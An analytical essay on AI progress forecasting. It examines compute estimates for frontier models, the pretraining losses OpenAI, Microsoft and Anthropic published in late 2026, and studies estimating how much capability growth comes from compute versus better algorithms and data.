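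A fourfold error in estimated compute matters to forecasts because it equals about ten months of growth when the biggest runs grow fivefold a year. It also changes how much past progress analysts attribute to compute. If a model took a quarter of the compute an analyst assumed, better methods must have contributed four times more to its capability than the analyst thought.

Epoch AI extrapolated from its own estimates that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Anthropic released many of 2026's best-known models, and most of them were below that threshold, so the projection now looks too high unless other developers trained more large models than expected.

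### Grok and the Chinese models

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has relied on very large training runs more openly than any of its rivals, with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4. Yet in November 2026, Musk said that the forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. He had no obvious reason to run down his own product, so the remark is worth taking seriously, though he was giving an opinion and not reporting a test.

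xAI hasn't said how much compute Grok 4.8 took. If it took at least as much as Grok 4, and Opus 5.5 was one of the Claude models below 10^26, then xAI used at least five times as much compute to make a worse model. But Nesov thinks Opus 5.5 was probably above 10^26. At 3 × 10^26, the ratio to Grok 4 would be less than two, and a modest difference in methods could explain the result. The Grok comparison is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, and most of its force comes from Grok 4 and the earlier Claude models, where the estimates are a little better.

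xAI's advantage in hardware may also have shrunk. Its Colossus 1 data centre was the largest in the world for AI when it opened in August 2024. The record for a single site has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which implies that by June 2026 the largest site had about nine times the capacity of Colossus 1. A company that led on compute in 2024 had to keep building at that pace just to stay level.

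Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models, are short of chips, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are only six to seven months behind the American companies. That gap is smaller than one might expect if capability depended only on compute. The article estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months if the Chinese companies couldn't follow American work. They train on the output of American models, copy proven methods, and buy similar RL tasks at lower prices. By these estimates, the Chinese companies halve the gap by drawing on research that American companies did with much more compute.

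In June, thezvi argued that Chinese models were further behind than their benchmark scores indicated, and suggested that DeepSeek v4 was a sensible choice mainly for users who wanted a cheap model. If he is right, the chip shortage has set Chinese developers back by more than the estimated six months.

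## Training losses published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft

AGI timeline arguments link compute to capability through pretraining loss. Outsiders had to guess at the compute used to train the leading commercial models, and they knew almost nothing about the losses until 22 November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki published those of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. He wanted to persuade developers to agree on limits to AI development defined partly by loss. Microsoft then gave the loss for one of its models, and on 4 December Jared Kaplan replied with Anthropic's losses. For the first time, outsiders could compare a released model's pretraining loss with the capability of the finished product.

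### What OpenAI measured

Pachocki reports the log-perplexity of base models, which have finished pretraining but not begun post-training. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and OpenAI keeps it out of the training data. At each point in the code, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Reversing the logarithm gives the perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

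The table combines approximate figures from Pachocki's essay, more exact ones from 机器之心, and Microsoft's figure. The last column assumes natural logarithms, the usual convention.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.4 |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 2.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.1 |
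| Unreleased OpenAI model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.1 |

Models trained on huge internet datasets have often seen the questions in public tests, or close variants, during training, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. The GPT-4.5 team therefore relied on internal text for testing, including OpenAI's code repository. Pachocki says he published the code figures because OpenAI relies on them most to judge its pretraining.

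He also concedes that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given what they were trained on. The same problem could affect newer models. If OpenAI has been adding more code to its training data, loss on code will have fallen faster than loss on other kinds of text. Lourie and colleagues showed with small models how much the choice of test text can matter.

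### Comparing one loss with another

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. thezvi mentions a concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the published figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict because each contains more text. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 1% fewer tokens, an equally good model would have a loss about 0.009 higher, which is more than the measured gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. So OpenAI's pretraining may have improved more between those two models than the table shows.

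Microsoft's loss can be compared directly with OpenAI's because Microsoft used OpenAI's test set, with permission, and its model uses the same tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman called this a special case. He suggested that laboratories with different tokenizers might report bits per byte, which is the total prediction error divided by the size of the text instead of by the number of tokens. They would still need a common test text. Anthropic's losses run from 0.313 down to 0.225, but Anthropic measured them on different data, so they aren't evidence that Claude models predict text better than OpenAI's.

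Two models with the same tokenizer and test set can still differ in loss for reasons that don't affect the finished product. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, near the end of pretraining, and how they do this changes the final loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan points out that a developer trying to evade a limit could use this, or a mismatch between the format of the test text and the training text, to make a base model look worse without weakening the model that RL produces. Developers also choose different learning-rate schedules and text formats for ordinary reasons, so small differences in loss between companies don't mean much.

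The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Chance has less effect on comparisons when models are tested on the same text, because an unusually hard file raises every model's loss. A larger sample of the same code would still not test the models on other kinds of text.

Pachocki lists four limits of loss as a measure: it is hard to compare across laboratories, it doesn't correspond to any task people care about, it doesn't reflect progress made outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Google DeepMind researchers add that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A model can predict text well by reproducing common human mistakes.

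### New abilities at lower losses

Pachocki argues for using loss mainly because it has tracked a long series of new abilities. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-3.5, with a loss of 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, which led OpenAI to train reasoning models. Below 0.8, models became far better at cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and Pachocki says groundbreaking results began when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

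Earlier research gives some support to the idea of thresholds. Du (2024) tested language models on 12 datasets and found that pretraining loss predicted performance regardless of model size or the amount of training data. On some tasks, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, which was the same for all of these tasks.

OpenAI's history is much weaker evidence for thresholds than a controlled experiment. The models that solved open problems had lower loss than their predecessors, but they also had newer RL and came out later, when nearly everything about AI development had improved. thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of what happened in mathematics but doubts that it shows lower loss was the cause. Testing that would require two models with the same post-training and different losses, or the same loss and different post-training.

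Matching abilities to losses afterwards is also different from predicting them. The forecaster and AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki now expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. That isn't enough to forecast AGI, because no one has derived the loss at which a model could do the full range of human cognitive work.

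### The drop in 2026

OpenAI's losses barely changed for almost three years and then fell quickly. According to thezvi, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5. The recent improvement began with GPT-5.3. The flat period is consistent with Epoch AI's explanation that OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller base model than GPT-4.5's and focused on post-training.

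*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, also wrote the biological anchors report. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The size of the acceleration depends on the fitting method, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times.

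When Pachocki's next window opens depends heavily on whether the new pace continues. OpenAI's unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. If the loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the earlier pace, it would reach 0.70 in about a year and a half and 0.68 in nearly two and a half years. The faster pace has lasted only nine months, which is a short record for choosing between these dates.

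In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) sees the figures as evidence that pretraining is still producing gains, and he seems right about the present. In late 2024, when laboratories were reportedly disappointed with their largest runs, it was reasonable to suspect that pretraining would bring few further gains. OpenAI has since lowered its loss by much more than it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5. But the years when the loss was flat also show that a company can keep improving its products for a long time without releasing a better base model.

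Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of how the company measured it. thezvi thinks this is unlikely but possible. Anthropic's losses offer a partial check because they come from a different dataset. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 to 0.279, or 11% in 23 months. By November 2026, 21 months later, its best internal model had reached 0.225, a further 19% fall. Its best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, was at 0.237, or 15% below Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This acceleration is much milder than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR also finds that Anthropic's loss appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and suggests that part of the difference comes from how flat OpenAI's curve was beforehand. An artifact in OpenAI's data could therefore have exaggerated the acceleration, but it probably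 didn't create all of it.

### Did more compute lower the loss?

Based on the scaling experiments, more compute should lower loss, so larger training runs alone could explain the drop. In a footnote to his essay, Pachocki attributes the drop mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to automation. He does not say how much came from research and how much from compute.

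A rough calculation suggests that a bigger training run can't fully explain GPT-6.2 Astra's lower loss. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and its loss was about 0.034 lower. Astra's loss is another 0.115 lower. If each tenfold increase in compute lowered loss by 0.034, Astra would have needed about 2,400 times the compute of GPT-4.5. That is at least several hundred times the compute of Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI knows of, and diminishing returns would raise the number. The change of tokenizer may have hidden part of GPT-4.5's improvement, but even if the true gain was twice as large, Astra would have needed about 50 times the compute of GPT-4.5. Better methods or data probably account for much of the fall in loss.

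Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion. Claude Opus 5.5 had a loss of 0.243 in September, lower than the 0.248 of Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the larger tier. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the compute for either model, so Opus 5.5 might have reached its lower loss by training on more text. But Nesov's explanation, that it benefited from new methods, seems more natural for a smaller model.

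Outsiders can't estimate compute from loss either, because nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss that any amount of compute could reach. On Chinchilla's original figures, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.5, the fall from 0.761 to 0.732 would remove 11% of the loss above it, about what doubling the compute would achieve. If the floor were 0.7, the same fall would remove nearly half, which would take about 65 times the compute.

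Loss can therefore fall as compute rises in a controlled experiment, yet not measure compute in a commercial model. That makes it useful for testing the effective-compute version of the timeline claim. Analysts can use loss to measure how much pretraining has improved before anyone tests the finished model, which avoids the circularity of inferring better methods from benchmark scores. Kaplan says that Anthropic can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It is still unclear how closely the finished model's capability depends on its strength at that stage.

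### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan compared the losses with the models' AECI scores. The table gives his figures as 机器之心 reports them, and IT之家 reports the same values, slightly rounded. OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses are on different scales.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
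| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. On Epoch AI's version of the index, 22 points is about the gap between InstructGPT and GPT-4, and GPT-4 used roughly 70 times as much training compute as InstructGPT. Claude Sonnet gained more than 10 points across three versions with the same loss. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3.

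The identical losses of GPT-4o and o1 also support Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's base model. If that guess is right, comparing the two is close to an experiment that changes only the stages after pretraining. Their different capabilities don't contradict the finding that base models with equal loss have equal capabilities, because OpenAI changed the models after pretraining.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to RL, as Kaplan does. Inference compute also contributed, because RL taught o1 and o3 to use long reasoning productively. The Claude figures show a similar pattern. Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which had no extended reasoning mode, scored only 3 points higher than 3.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which added that mode, scored nearly 8 points higher than 3.6. AECI scores don't separate what a model learned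 in training from what it gains by thinking for longer.

These gains took little extra training compute. If Epoch AI's estimate for o1 is right, a forecast based on the size of its training run would have shown almost no improvement over GPT-4o, yet o1 scored 15.5 points higher.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had roughly the same style of post-training, since neither reasons at length before answering. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss and scored 10 points higher, so better pretraining did produce a more capable model here, as the milder form of the run-size claim predicts. Loss fails as a guide to capability when comparing models from before and after a major change in post-training.

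The table is also a problem for the effective-compute version. If analysts judge effective compute by pretraining loss, GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same amount but differed by 22 points. Analysts could define effective compute more broadly to include gains from RL and longer reasoning, but then they could no longer measure it by loss, and the circularity would return unless they found another independent measure.

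Microsoft's result needs the same caution because Suleyman's figure is for a model before post-training. MAI-2 Base and GPT-5.6 Sol's base model have similar losses, but based on Kaplan's evidence, two products built on equally good base models could differ by more than 20 points.

### Why the index did not speed up with the loss

Techkoll reports that, according to METR, neither the ECI nor METR's own Capability Index (MCI) showed a break in trend when loss began falling faster. If lower loss reliably brought more capability, OpenAI's capability scores should have started rising much faster in 2026.

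By Kaplan's figures, the AECI score rose 10 points between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 while loss fell by 0.028. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141, five times as much. At the same rate, the score would have risen about 50 points, but it rose 27, including any gain from improved RL over the same period. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models get closer to the floor. That hasn't yet happened on this index, although index points may not be a good measure of leaps in intelligence.

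In a research note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest as an explanation that models differ both in how good their pretraining is and in how effectively they use a long series of output tokens. Log-perplexity measures only single predictions, whereas benchmarks in the ECI and MCI let models write as much as is useful. A model that gets better at long reasoning can therefore improve its scores while its loss stays almost the same. Kinniment and colleagues think the balance between the two factors has shifted over the history of OpenAI's models.

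The note presents a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports. But the hypothesis fits Kaplan's table well. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's models improved mainly because they learned to reason at length, and their loss hardly changed. In 2026, pretraining improved rapidly. If gains from reasoning slowed at about the same time, the index could have kept rising at a steady rate while the main cause of the rise changed.

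A smooth capability trend would then be poor evidence that a single process, such as growth in training compute, produces it. The trend could continue because developers find new sources of progress as older ones weaken, but the scaling laws don't guarantee that they will. In Kaplan's comparison, Claude Sonnet gained 10 points over three versions without any improvement in loss, so a slowdown in pretraining need not slow capability gains immediately.

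## Statistical studies that separate compute from better algorithms

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, but Anthropic has not published the data behind that judgment. Outside researchers have tried to measure how much compute and algorithms each contribute by fitting statistical models to the compute, release dates and test scores of many AI systems. Their estimates matter for AGI timelines because they indicate how much progress would slow if training runs stopped growing.

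### Why compute and time are hard to separate

Suppose capability depends on compute and on algorithms that improve steadily with time:

capability = a × log₁₀(compute) + b × time

Here a is the capability gain from a tenfold increase in compute, and b is the yearly gain from better methods at constant compute. Suppose capability rises 13 points a year while the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, or 0.65 orders of magnitude. Then 0.65a + b = 13, which is one equation with two unknowns. If every model lies exactly on the trend, each row of this table fits the data perfectly.

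| a | b | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability | Yearly gain if compute stops growing | Shortfall of a model with a tenth of the usual compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | None | 0 | 20 points |
| 15 | 3.25 | 1.6-fold | 3.25 points | 15 points |
| 10 | 6.5 | 4.5-fold | 6.5 points | 10 points |
| 5 | 9.75 | 89-fold | 9.75 points | 5 points |

Statisticians call this an identification problem. More models on the same trend wouldn't help, because all four rows predict the same scores for them. Only models with unusually much or little compute for their date can distinguish between the rows, as the last column shows. Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 are all off the trend, but they come from companies with different methods, so comparing them again mixes the effects of compute and algorithms. Families such as Llama 3 provide the cleanest evidence, because one company trained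 the models in several sizes with the same recipe.

The third column is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, which equals 10^(b/a). Because a, the return to compute, is in the denominator of the exponent, a moderate error in a produces a very large error in the efficiency estimate. This is the main reason the published figures vary so much.

### Threefold a year in older language models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They gathered about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 whose size, training data and loss on standard collections of text were known. They then modified the Chinchilla formula so that a model of a given size behaves, with each passing year, like a larger model trained on more data:

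L = A / (N·e^(nt))^α + B / (D·e^(dt))^β

N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, t is the time in years, and n and d are the yearly rates at which better algorithms make parameters and data more effective. The team tried about 90 versions of this model and judged each by how well it predicted data left out of the fit. Overall, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. The 90% interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to yearly gains from 64-fold down to about 1.5-fold.

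At that rate, efficiency would have grown 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it supplied slightly under two-thirds of the combined growth, measured in orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues cautioned that their data contain no direct evidence of even a 10,000-fold efficiency gain.

The method assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms on any given date. Parker Whitfill examined what happens if that is false in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). If the companies with the largest datasets also have the best algorithms, for example, a statistical model can't tell which of the two lowered the loss. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed avoid this problem, and they suggest that the 2024 analysis attributes too little of the improvement to data and too much to the passage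 of time. Whitfill roughly estimates that it overstates the rate of progress about ninefold, which, taken literally, would reduce a threefold gain each year to a gain of about 13%. Anson Ho, the 2024 study's lead author, later called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and a sixfold estimate

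Loss on a few old texts doesn't capture what recent models can do, and no single benchmark lasts long enough to replace it. Early models all score near zero on a hard test, and later ones all score near 100% on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI, which places models and benchmarks on one scale:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

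C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

A computer adjusts every C, D and α until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The 2025 study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The method can compare two models that never took the same test if other models' results connect the tests. The units are arbitrary. The paper sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to zero, and one of its units equals about 24 points on the public ECI.

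A single capability score leaves out some differences between models. Claude models, for example, do better at repairing software than their scores on the index predict, and worse on a test that uses images. Still, the scores account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon.

The fit uses no information about dates or training compute, so Ho and colleagues could then test how capability relates to both. They used the equation

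C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To get around the identification problem, they estimated k only from models with the same recipe, namely four models each from Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. The average was 0.168, equivalent to about 9 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute. With k fixed, they calculated b for models at the frontier and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

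Better methods would add about 0.3 units of capability a year at constant compute, a little over half the frontier's actual pace of 0.55. But this estimate is based on twelve models from one company. Llama 2's value for k gives an efficiency gain of fourfold a year, and Llama 3.1's gives about twentyfold. Including the statistical error for each family, the gain ranges from 1 to 50 times a year.

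### Catching up with a known capability

In 2025, Aaron Scher studied a narrower question, how quickly the compute needed to match a given capability falls once some developer has reached it. For each of a series of thresholds on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, he identified the models that reached the threshold with less compute than any earlier model that had reached it. He fitted a line through those models to estimate how much the required compute fell each year. The median across thresholds was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold.

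One critic objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B drove the result. The critic argued that their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for weak algorithms, so the next efficient model to match them would make progress look enormous. Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell to 44-fold, the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. The spread of the estimates is a more serious problem, because one threshold gave a gain of twofold a year and another gave nearly 30,000-fold. Epoch AI gives an even more extreme example. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and used perhaps a fifth of the compute. If that pace held for a year, the gain would be 5^12, or about 240 million-fold.

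Unlike leaders, followers also know that the goal is achievable and can train on a stronger model's output. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation can't produce capabilities beyond the teacher's in the same way, so Scher's figures are better evidence of how quickly rivals can copy a capability than of how soon someone will build AGI.

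*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found a similar contrast between leading models and cheaper ones. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, scored on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its regression estimates the effect of compute while allowing for the release period and the developer. Methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or somewhat more than threefold a year. Within companies, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after the same adjustments.

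At the frontier, however, compute mattered most. The table breaks down the improvement from Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, to GPT-4.5, the best in the last. The improvement is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers after a correction for guessing.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the industry | +0.7 |
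| Difference between the two companies | +0.3 |
| Difference specific to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is doubtful. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 10 to 40 times Epoch AI's estimate. In their regression, each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. With Epoch AI's figure, the contribution of compute would fall to between 1.6 and 2.1, and much or all of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency would disappear. Compute would still be the largest contributor, and they got a similar result without models that had such estimates. But they also excluded reasoning models, so their study does not cover the most important change of method in 2024 and 2025.

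### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Most of these studies assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by training old and new designs side by side. They started with a small transformer and replaced its modern components with older ones. Most of the modern components each improved efficiency less than twofold on their own. Together with the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, they gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain, so the improvements partly overlap.

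The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to about 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
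|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold |
| From Kaplan's to Chinchilla's split between parameters and data | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold |

The total corresponds to about 2.1-fold a year. Two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, and both save more compute as models grow. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which researchers switched to transformers in 2018, then invented nothing for seven years but kept making models larger. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold with scale, the usual method would show tenfold algorithmic progress over those seven years.

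The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is the baseline. A modern transformer with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token, gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM as both grow. Relative to an ordinary transformer, it stays twice as efficient, so the yearly gain is zero. A forecaster who takes the 63% rate as evidence that today's models will keep becoming more efficient could be badly wrong.

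These experiments used very small models, with at most 29 million parameters. Extending their results to 2023 requires extrapolating by several orders of magnitude, and the 352-fold figure is sensitive to small errors in the LSTM's curve. The team also did not test improvements in data or RL.

Better data may explain much of what remains. Epoch AI notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold efficiency gain each year would imply a million-fold difference between two fairly similar designs. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the main change has been in the training data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, much of it generated by other models for the tasks that customers care about.

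In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han separated the effects of data and training recipes by combining public recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Together, they improved it only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, which can also learn from lower-quality text. They also point out that many recipe changes make very large runs possible but don't save compute in small ones. Their result doesn't cover synthetic data or RL tasks, in which companies have recently invested heavily.

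### How much of the growth comes from algorithms

If efficiency grows by a factor g each year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, algorithms supply this share of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude:

share = log(g) / (log(g) + log(4.5))

| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small experiments | 1.57-fold | 23% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1-fold | 33% |
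| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 42% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 54% |
| Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) | 60% |
| Scher, catching up (median) | 16-fold | 65% |

The share of progress credited to better algorithms, which here include better data, changes much less than the efficiency estimates do, because it depends on their logarithms. Doubling the estimate from threefold to sixfold raises the share by only 12 percentage points. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that compute and algorithms have both contributed a lot. Algorithms contributed more than half only if the efficiency gain, g, exceeds 4.5, and the studies can't determine whether it does.

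The share of growth that comes from efficiency also depends on whose compute is being measured. If the compute used for one company's released models only doubled each year, a threefold annual gain in efficiency would supply 61% of the growth in effective compute. Kaplan could therefore be right about Claude even if the industry's efficiency gains are no faster than the 2024 estimate.

### The circularity objection

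Most of these efficiency estimates depend on how capable the new models are, so the effective-compute version of the timeline claim risks being circular. Suppose a model scores ten points higher than its training compute predicts. An analyst concludes that its algorithms are better, raises the estimate of its effective compute to match, and finds that effective compute predicts its capability perfectly. If the model had scored ten points lower than predicted, the analyst would have lowered the estimate and found the same perfect fit, so no result could count against the claim.

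Researchers can measure the return to compute separately by comparing models within a family that share a recipe. Ho and colleagues built their capability scale without using compute, so their method did not guarantee that Meta's larger models would score higher than its smaller ones, or that the pattern would be regular. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ran a similar test on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. They compared training compute with time horizons, which they mostly inferred from benchmark scores. A straight line on logarithmic axes, with the same slope for both families, explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for the family and the benchmark. The line fit reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude.

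The line flattened somewhat at the top. Whitfill and colleagues suggest this may be because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less data per parameter. When they replaced actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, the figure rose to 95%.

This reply answers the charge of circularity for the return to compute, but not for the rate of algorithmic progress, which is still measured as whatever improvement is left after accounting for compute. A real test has to fix both numbers first, then compare the resulting predictions with individual models. The table does this using the 2025 study's average values and Epoch AI's central estimates of compute, with GPT-4.5 set at ten times GPT-4's compute.

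| Step | Predicted change in capability | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | +0.96 | +0.49 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | −0.06 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | +0.90 | +1.05 |

The prediction for the whole period is fairly good, but this is weak support because Ho and colleagues estimated the efficiency rate from frontier models of the same years. The predictions for the two shorter steps are poor: they overestimate GPT-4.5 and miss the entire improvement in GPT-5, which benefited from RL and long reasoning. The effective-compute claim can therefore be proven wrong if analysts fix the efficiency rate beforehand, and it was wrong for these individual releases. It better describes progress over several years, when gains from occasional changes of method average out.

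### Compute as a source of better algorithms

Separating compute from algorithms could also be misleading, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. If growth in compute for experiments produces the efficiency gains, a slowdown in chips would slow growth in both parts of effective compute.

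Whitfill and colleagues describe this possibility with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is METR's time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how quickly efficiency improves. E is experiment compute, λ measures how strongly research speeds up as E grows, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises.

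Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ / A^β. When experiment compute grows steadily, efficiency catches up until this ratio stops changing, and from then on

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Suppose λ/β is 1 and both kinds of compute grow fourfold a year. Efficiency then also grows fourfold, so effective compute grows 16-fold. If compute growth slows to twofold a year, efficiency growth eventually slows to twofold as well, and effective compute grows only fourfold. Measured in orders of magnitude, halving the growth of compute eventually halves the growth of effective compute. A forecaster who treated algorithmic progress as independent of compute would have expected effective compute to grow eightfold.

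OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon of its models both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. If training and experiments also keep the same shares of research compute, it follows that each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. The time horizon then grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of research compute.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported by The Information, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. If the flattening at the top of their scaling line is real, the delays would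 be longer still, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would come seven years late instead of two.

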